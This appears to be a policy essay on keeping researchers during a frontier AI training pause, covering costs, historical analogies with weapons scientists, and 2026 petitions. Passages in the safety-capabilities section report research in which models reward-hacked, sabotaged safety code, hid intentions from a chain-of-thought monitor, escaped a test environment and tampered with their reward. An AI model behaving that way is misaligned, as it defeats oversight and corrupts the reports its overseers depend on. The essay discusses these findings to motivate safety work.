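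Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had led work on reasoning models, resigned in January after seven years. He wanted to study continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without forgetting what it knew. People close to him said the company's leaders refused his requests for more staff and computing power, and that he reached a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thought the existing approach was more promising.

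The other two people the newspaper named as having left were unhappy with their work, but a shortage of computing time was not the reported reason. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how models should behave, joined Anthropic. Two people familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her the "impossible" task of protecting the mental health of users who became attached to ChatGPT. Tom Cunningham left the economics team after suggesting that its research had started to promote the company.

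Chen rejected this account of OpenAI's priorities. He said that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's computing power and investment, and that the company had hundreds of projects on questions beyond any single product. Even if Chen is right about the total, Tworek could still have had good reason to leave, because researchers care mostly about whether their own projects get resources.

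None of the reported reasons for leaving was pay. These people came to value their work less, and they left even though their stock was rising. A paused developer would repeat OpenAI's mistake if it moved a researcher to a safety project and then refused her the chips to do it, though unlike the people who left OpenAI, she would not have asked for the project.

### Evidence from weapons scientists

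Governments have faced a similar problem with people who knew how to build weapons. The United States carried out its last nuclear explosive test in September 1992. Its weapons designers could no longer check their designs by exploding them, but the government still needed them to maintain the existing weapons. It replaced the tests with a programme called stockpile stewardship, which used supercomputer simulations and powerful lasers and cost about $4.5 billion a year.

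Congress later asked a commission led by retired admiral Henry Chiles whether this was enough to keep the expertise. The Chiles Commission reported in March 1999 that the laboratories and factories had managed so far, but it was seriously worried about the future. The workforce was ageing, the labour market was tight, and there was no long-term plan for hiring. It recommended giving the contractors that ran the sites more freedom over pay and recruitment, and using retired staff more. The report is an informed judgment, but it could not estimate an effect size because the commission had no comparison group.

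Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed designers at the American nuclear weapons laboratories for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that much of the designers' skill was judgment acquired by designing and testing weapons under experienced colleagues, and that new staff could not fully acquire it without testing. The same may be true of large training runs. Researchers who spent three years on monitoring would still remember how to rescue a failing run, but newcomers would not have learned how.

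The American case is encouraging evidence that redeployment can work when it is generously resourced. But a bomb designer could not take her skills to a competitor, because her only other lawful employer in the country was the rival government laboratory, which had also stopped testing. Her new work also concerned the same weapons, whereas a pretraining researcher who moves to evaluation changes her task and, to some extent, her goal.

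After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid Russian weapons scientists to do civilian research, partly to stop them from working for hostile states. To test whether this helped, Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). Roughly 20% said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Those who had received Western grants were significantly less willing to consider it.

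This is the closest older evidence on whether interesting work keeps people from joining a rival, but it has two large weaknesses. Scientists who win Western grants may already be better connected to the West and less inclined to move to North Korea. The survey also asked what people would consider, and saying you would consider a move is much easier than making one. The comparison with AI is also loose, since joining a rival laboratory in San Francisco involves no moral taboo, danger or new language.

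Ina Ganguli's *Saving Soviet Science* (2017) has a much stronger design. In the early 1990s the financier George Soros funded $500 grants, worth many months' salary, for more than 28,000 Soviet scientists. Eligibility depended largely on having published enough papers in good journals, so Ganguli could compare scientists just above the threshold with similar ones just below it. For scientists near the threshold, a grant more than doubled the number of papers they later published and made them significantly more likely to stay in science.

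The scheme cost only about $14 million, but a paused developer shouldn't expect a similar return. The Soviet scientists' pay had collapsed, and many were choosing between research and any job that would feed their families, whereas AI researchers have several very well-paid research jobs to choose from. The grants also let people continue their own research. Scientists who can keep doing good science often stay when better-paid work is available elsewhere, and that lesson applies to AI researchers too.

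Later audits of the aid programmes show why it matters who gets moved. In 2007 GAO, the congressional auditor, examined 97 projects under one Department of Energy programme and found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists involved claimed no experience with weapons. Officials could report helping a large number of scientists, although many had never posed the risk the programme was meant to reduce. A developer could make the same mistake by counting the engineers it has transferred while the people a rival most wants are still waiting for their training run to restart.

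### Whether safety work undoes part of the pause

Much safety work also makes models more capable. If a developer stops a training run and asks the same researchers to improve its models' behaviour, it may end the pause with a much more capable model than it expected.

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it to make models follow human intentions. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, and raters preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The method turned chatbots into successful products and brought heavy investment into the field.

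*Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, found a more general overlap by comparing models' scores on safety benchmarks with their scores on tests of general ability. Scores on several safety benchmarks, including popular tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge, rose almost in step with general ability. Researchers trying to improve those scores could easily spend their time making models more capable. Other measures did not follow this pattern. For example, more capable models had more knowledge useful for making weapons, so they scored worse on safety.

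The work done in 2026 also serves both safety and capabilities. Models learn less of the intended skill from RL environments in which they can cheat, so the environments that Anthropic repaired during its April freeze probably train models that are more capable as well as more honest. OpenAI's security sprint produced isolated environments in which agents can reproduce a flaw, attempt a fix and check the result. These are useful for defence, but they could also be used for RL, which needs tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI hasn't said that it uses them for training.

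One good reply to the objection is that the overlap between safety and capabilities work varies enormously between tasks, so a developer can choose tasks with little overlap. Restricting access to weights doesn't make a model more capable. Monitoring can even slow development, as OpenAI's extra 20% of computing shows.

Small differences in how safety research is done can affect whether it also advances capabilities. In the 2025 paper *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another's chain of thought for cheating on coding tasks. They also tried penalising the cheating the monitor found during training. A little of this pressure made the model both more capable and better behaved, but with too much, the model went on cheating and hid its intentions. Using the monitor only to watch, and not in the reward, avoids that danger.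 It also gives up the gain in capability, which is an advantage during a pause.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that when a model learned to cheat on programming tasks, it also began to misbehave elsewhere, for instance by sabotaging code for safety research. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This made the model safer without making it any better at programming.

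In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which it deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real RL environments that had proved open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, and it tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's earlier model and its public ones did not misbehave to the same degree. If flawed environments produce behaviour like that, repairing them is part of the pause's purpose, even if doing so also helps the next model learn faster.

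The other reply is that researchers who leave also do capabilities work, and they start immediately. Suppose a developer halts the work of 100 capabilities researchers for a year. If it leaves them idle, 30 go straight to rivals and do 30 person-years of capabilities work there. If it moves them to safety projects, only 10 leave, and they do 10 person-years. The other 90 spend the year on safety, but a fifth of their work also advances capabilities, equivalent to another 18 person-years. The total is 28 person-years, slightly less than the 30 from leaving them idle.

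The figures are invented, and the result depends on them. With the assumed departures, redeployment adds to total progress if more than about 22% of the safety work also advances capability. If rivals would have filled half the jobs with equally good people, the threshold falls to 11%. The developer can stay below the threshold by steering people towards access control, monitoring and evaluation, and by leaving the methods that most improve training until later. Some researchers will find these the dullest of the listed tasks, so the developer may have to accept a little more overlap with capability work to keep those researchers.

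Any gain in capability also mostly stays hidden until training restarts. Repaired environments and cheaper monitoring improve the next run all at once, so a model trained after a six-month pause may be further ahead of its predecessor than the time between them would suggest. The developer should ask transferred teams to record which of their results would also speed up training. Whoever decides on the restart can then plan safeguards for the model those results will produce, which may be stronger than the one the developer stopped training.

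## Combining the tools for a short, a long and a shared pause

The right combination of tools depends on how long the pause lasts, which the developer often doesn't know at the start. A bonus that makes sense for a six-month pause is wasted on a two-week one, and several tools that work for six months stop working long before two years.

An invented developer in California has 500 technical staff, each paid $500,000 in salary and $1 million in vesting stock a year. A pause would stop the main work of 150 of them. The developer has listed the 50 people who would do the most damage by leaving. In this example, 10% of staff normally leave each year, and a pause doubles this to 20%. The 10% is close to what SignalFire's older figures imply for Anthropic. The 20% is a guess, because no developer has published its attrition during a pause.

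The expected number of leavers is

N × (1 − (1 − a)^t)

If N staff are employed at the start of a pause and yearly attrition is a, then N × (1 − (1 − a)^t) of them would leave over a pause of t years. With 500 staff and 20% attrition, a six-month pause would lose 500 × (1 − 0.8^0.5), or about 53 people.

| Length of pause | Leavers at 10% a year | Leavers at 20% a year | Extra leavers |
|---|---|---|---|
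| Two weeks | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Six months | 26 | 53 | 27 |
| Two years | 95 | 180 | 85 |

The formula leaves out new hires and assumes a steady rate of departures. Real departures would probably start slowly, because people need weeks to get another job offer, and speed up as people lost patience. If the pause raised attrition only to 12%, the developer would lose about five extra people in six months instead of 27, and most of a large retention budget would be wasted. The developer should therefore start with the cheap tools and add money as the pause lengthens or resignations rise.

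### What to settle before the announcement

A developer may have to stop without warning, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach, so it should make these preparations before any pause and update them every few months.

1. Agree the list of 50 and a pay band for each person on it. Mark anyone who will help decide on the restart, because their pay must not depend on it.
2. Settle the stock terms. The developer fixes its grant dates for the year, states in writing whether vesting continues during leave, and drafts a price guarantee that the board can approve in a day.
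3. Find work for all 150 people. If the developer has 40 safety and security specialists who can each guide two newcomers, they can take 80. The other 70 can move as five whole teams under their own managers, each with a self-contained problem and a stated number of chips.

The developer should tell all staff about the pause at the same time. At a listed company, news of a pause can move the share price, so anyone who hears early becomes an insider. Managers can then meet the halted teams the same day, with the tasks ready. If nobody knows when the pause will end, the developer should at least tell staff what would end it and when they will get the next update.

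### Two weeks

The developer should pay no bonuses for a two-week pause. Giving all 500 people $100,000 each would cost about $50 million, or $25 million per person kept even if it prevented both extra departures. Unvested stock gives people enough reason to stay without any change, since only about $38,000 of each person's stock vests in that time. The developer shouldn't offer paid notice either, because three months' notice would outlast the pause.

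The 150 people with halted work cost about $9 million over the fortnight, which the developer would pay with or without the pause. They don't have time to learn a new field, but they can repair training environments, secure the systems they built, or take a postponed holiday. They can also write up failed experiments, so that the developer has a record if they later resign. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI used its August halt partly in this way, shifting resources towards safety.

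Short pauses may become routine. Anthropic has said that for the first 14 days after training each model, it will not use that model for research on making models more capable, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Safety and security work can go ahead. Researchers can plan around these pauses because they know about them in advance, so very few should resign over them.

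A short delay doesn't necessarily hurt the share price. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, to $106.45, on the day the company announced its six-week delay. One day's trading can't show that the delay caused the rise, especially since Amodei's essay announcing it also included his proposals for legislation. But the rise gives a developer no reason to grant extra stock before its share price falls.

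### Six months

Over six months, researchers lose enough interesting work that some will take a rival's offer. The developer can add the tools in this order:

1. On the first day, the 150 people start their new tasks. Their pay for six months comes to about $112 million, far more than any bonus in this plan, so a badly run transfer can waste more money than a badly designed bonus.
2. After a month, if the end is not in sight, the developer starts the monthly credits described earlier, at $50,000 for each of the 50 people on the list, backdated to the start. The most this can cost is $15 million, or $3 million per departure prevented if it keeps five people.
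3. If the share price falls, the developer offers the price guarantee to all staff. About $250 million of stock vests in six months, so a lasting 30% fall would cost up to $75 million. If the price holds, the guarantee costs nothing.
4. Anyone on the list who resigns anyway can earn $300,000 by serving three months' notice. If six people accept, that costs $1.8 million on top of their normal pay.

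The plan costs about $17 million beyond normal pay if the share price holds and about $92 million if it falls by 30%. Offering the monthly credits to all 500 people would be much worse value. Even if this brought attrition back to normal, the developer would pay about $142 million to prevent 27 departures, or more than $5 million each.

Time off is the first tool to stop working, because by the second month most people have had the rest they wanted. The first round of safety tasks runs out next. Some teams will finish theirs by the fourth month and be idle again unless the developer has a second round ready.

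Anthropic is the closest real case, although its delay is much shorter. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers who had worked on making its models more capable have already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, in addition to the 100 or more people Anthropic is still transferring.

### Two years

At the higher rate, the developer loses 180 people in two years, more than a third of its technical staff. Even if the plan restored normal attrition, 95 would leave. A developer can't preserve a team for two years through retention alone, so it also has to recruit and train replacements.

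It can use the same tools at first, but several weaken:

- A temporary transfer stops feeling temporary. After about nine months, each person should choose between a permanent safety job, whatever small-scale research the pause allows, and leave with a right to return.
- Old stock grants run down. Without the usual yearly refresh grants, a researcher with $3 million unvested when the pause starts, one year into a four-year grant, has only $1 million when it ends.
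- The price guarantee becomes too expensive to keep open. Limiting it to stock that vests in the first year caps the cost of a 30% fall at about $150 million. After that, new grants at the lower price can take over.
- Paid notice loses its purpose. With the six-month half-life assumed earlier, a researcher who resigns after 18 months takes only an eighth of the original value with her, and a further three months' wait protects very little.

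The last point also affects the monthly credits, which would cost up to $60 million over two years for the same 50 people. In the first months, the developer pays mainly to keep recent methods away from rivals. By the second year, most of those methods are out of date, and the developer is paying to keep people who can restart and rescue a large training run. These may be different people. The developer should promise the credits for one year at a time so that it can change who receives them without breaking a promise, though anyone it drops may well leave.

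Know-how may go out of date even sooner. WPXI reported that the nonprofit METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If methods also became obsolete twice as fast, the half-life would fall from six months to three.

A long pause might help with some recruitment. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the effect but suspects that some candidates praise the practice to show that they fit the company's culture. A pause would probably also attract more safety researchers than people who want to run large training jobs. People who joined to train models could practise only on small runs, or not at all if the pause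 stopped those too.

### Checking whether the plan works

Two weeks is too short to tell whether resignations have risen. Even at the normal rate, four or more people would leave in about one fortnight in seven. Over three months, the developer would expect 13 people to leave at the normal rate and 27 at double that rate. At the normal rate, 20 or more would leave only about 4% of the time, so 20 is a reasonable threshold for an alarm.

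| Check | What to expect if the plan works | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Resignations | About 13 in three months | 20 or more, or a much higher rate in the halted teams than elsewhere |
| Where leavers go | A mix of rivals, startups, universities and time off | Several people from one team join the same rival |
| Requests to transfer back | A few, mostly when a task ends | A jump after an extension, or a sudden silence while resignations climb |
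| Outside offers declined | About the same share as before the pause | The share falls, or people stay only after a counteroffer |

Resignations are a late signal because people often decide to leave months before they go. Requests to transfer back come earlier, as long as managers don't punish people for asking. A sudden drop in these requests can mean that staff are happy in their new jobs or that they have given up on the company, and resignation figures help show which.

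The developer will never hear about most outside offers, so it should use the reported ones only to track change over time. It can also count how many candidates turn down its own job offers. Candidates have no unvested stock to lose by going elsewhere, so they may react to the pause before existing staff do.

The figures don't explain why people leave. If three people resign from a halted team and all complain about having too little computing time, getting more chips will do more to keep their colleagues than raising bonuses.

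### When every developer pauses

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both would do better if they cooperated. A developer loses time and researchers to its rivals if it pauses alone, and can gain both by carrying on if they pause first. The ability to hire a paused company's staff therefore makes the dilemma worse.

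In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its pretraining run while OpenAI released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave a reason why a cautious company might still refuse to stop for long. Suppose it thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if it leads, but only a 60% chance if someone else does. Stopping alone would then seem unwise, though stopping together with its rivals could still be worthwhile. The argument depends on the company's flattering belief that AI would go better under its lead, and its rivals probably believe the same about themselves.

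A shared pause should greatly reduce departures. Of the people who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. If the same is true of the invented developer, and all of these companies pause and stop hiring its staff, its attrition would fall from the normal 10% to 4%. Even if boredom doubled this to 8%, the developer would lose about 20 people in six months and 77 in two years, compared with 53 and 180 if it paused alone.

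Other employers would still make offers:

- New firms may fall outside the agreement, and investors would have a strong reason to fund one. An agreement that covers only today's largest developers would invite their researchers to start another.
- Companies in other countries may not take part. Amodei puts Chinese models 6 to 12 months behind American ones, so a two-year pause without China could use up the whole lead.
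- Trading firms, robotics companies and drug developers also want people with these skills. Those departures weaken the developer's team but mostly take know-how out of the race, so they do much less harm to the pause itself.

Companies inside the agreement may also start hiring again near the end of a shared pause, because each will want the strongest possible team for its first new run. They can't lawfully prevent this with a no-hire agreement, so the developer should save some retention money for the last few months, when offers are most likely to return.

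Controlling chips would make departures less dangerous, because a researcher who leaves can't train a frontier model without large numbers of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) discusses ways to find existing AI chips and monitor them. A researcher who joined a new firm could still pass on ideas, but the firm would struggle to use them at full scale in secret.

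The developers have not agreed on a shared pause. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that Sam Altman told OpenAI staff in September 2026 that he was willing to slow down alongside rivals. It also reported that companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to pause. Altman said publicly that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A joint pause would still carry the antitrust risk described earlier.

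UA.News reported that Amodei, who opposes a full pause, has proposed a law barring developers from using a much more powerful new model to improve later ones for the new model's first 60 to 90 days. That would give every American developer the same short, predictable interruption. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if all relevant parties joined it. His objection about authoritarian states doesn't settle that question.

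### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the petition that Jasmine Wang signed, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Published on 28 July, it says that AI companies may be close to automating their own research and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause, but did want the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

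OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, and its signers include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the heads of research at some newer firms. John Schulman of Thinking Machines added that he would like developers to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, also signed. The signatures suggest that some of the newer firms might be willing to join a pause, though they don't commit any company to one.

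Support varied between labs. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces Andrew Trask's count of early signatures, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Overall, about 4% had signed, at most half of Wang's later guess. Trask took the headcounts from LinkedIn, which may overstate them, and included all types of staff. thezvi also noted that xAI was absent.

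Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the petition was progress but too soft. He objected that it presented security measures and oversight as answers to self-improving AI, which he doubts they could contain. He thought it should have asked for the option to stop. thezvi agreed that this would have been better wording but thought far fewer people would have signed. One reader argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, and that this one was aimed at a government unlikely to listen. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that such letters make it politically safer for them to act.

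The petition probably does little to keep staff at a paused company in the short term. If it leads to a way to check that rivals have also paused, it could help retain staff more than any bonus, because the best rival offers would largely disappear.

### A pledge by researchers to stop together

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a way for researchers to start a shared pause themselves. Each signatory promises to stop advancing AI models for at least K months, but the promise takes effect only if at least N employees at every frontier developer sign. Crowdfunding works similarly, in that backers pay only if a project reaches its target.

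The proposal leaves N and K open and suggests first surveying researchers about what they would accept. A secure website would then verify each signatory's employer but keep names secret until the pledge took effect. Meanwhile, it would publish the number of signatures at each company without naming the companies. Signatories could later take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The suggested companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

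The author acknowledges serious obstacles. Employers might fire people who stop work, and some researchers couldn't afford months without pay. A researcher on an H-1B work visa who lost her job would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face consequences worse than losing a job. Any check of where someone works also risks alerting the employer.

One commenter objected that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would achieve little. The commenter also estimated that the less trustworthy developers were only two to five months behind, so a year-long pause would need people from xAI to take part. The author replied that companies still need their researchers, but agreed that time may be running out for a walkout to have a large effect.

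Requiring N people at every company also lets the least willing workforce block the pledge. Dropping the Chinese companies would make the pledge easier to trigger but leave rivals still working. A fixed number is also the same for small and large companies, and if most signatories were safety researchers, the pledge could take effect without stopping much capabilities work. Requiring a share of each company's capabilities researchers instead would fix these last two problems, but each person's job would be hard to verify through a website.

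The petition suggests that few people would sign a pledge to pause. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) recorded 1,134 signatories on the first day, and 267 of them were anonymous even though signing required no personal sacrifice. Researchers threatened to leave together when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, but Microsoft had offered them all jobs. A pledge to pause would probably need similar support, such as a fund to replace lost pay and employers ready to sponsor visas.

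If the pledge took effect, the hypothetical developer would face a pause it hadn't chosen, with many of its best researchers refusing their normal work. Firing them would free them to join any rival that was still training models. It would do better to give them the safety tasks it had prepared and keep their stock vesting.
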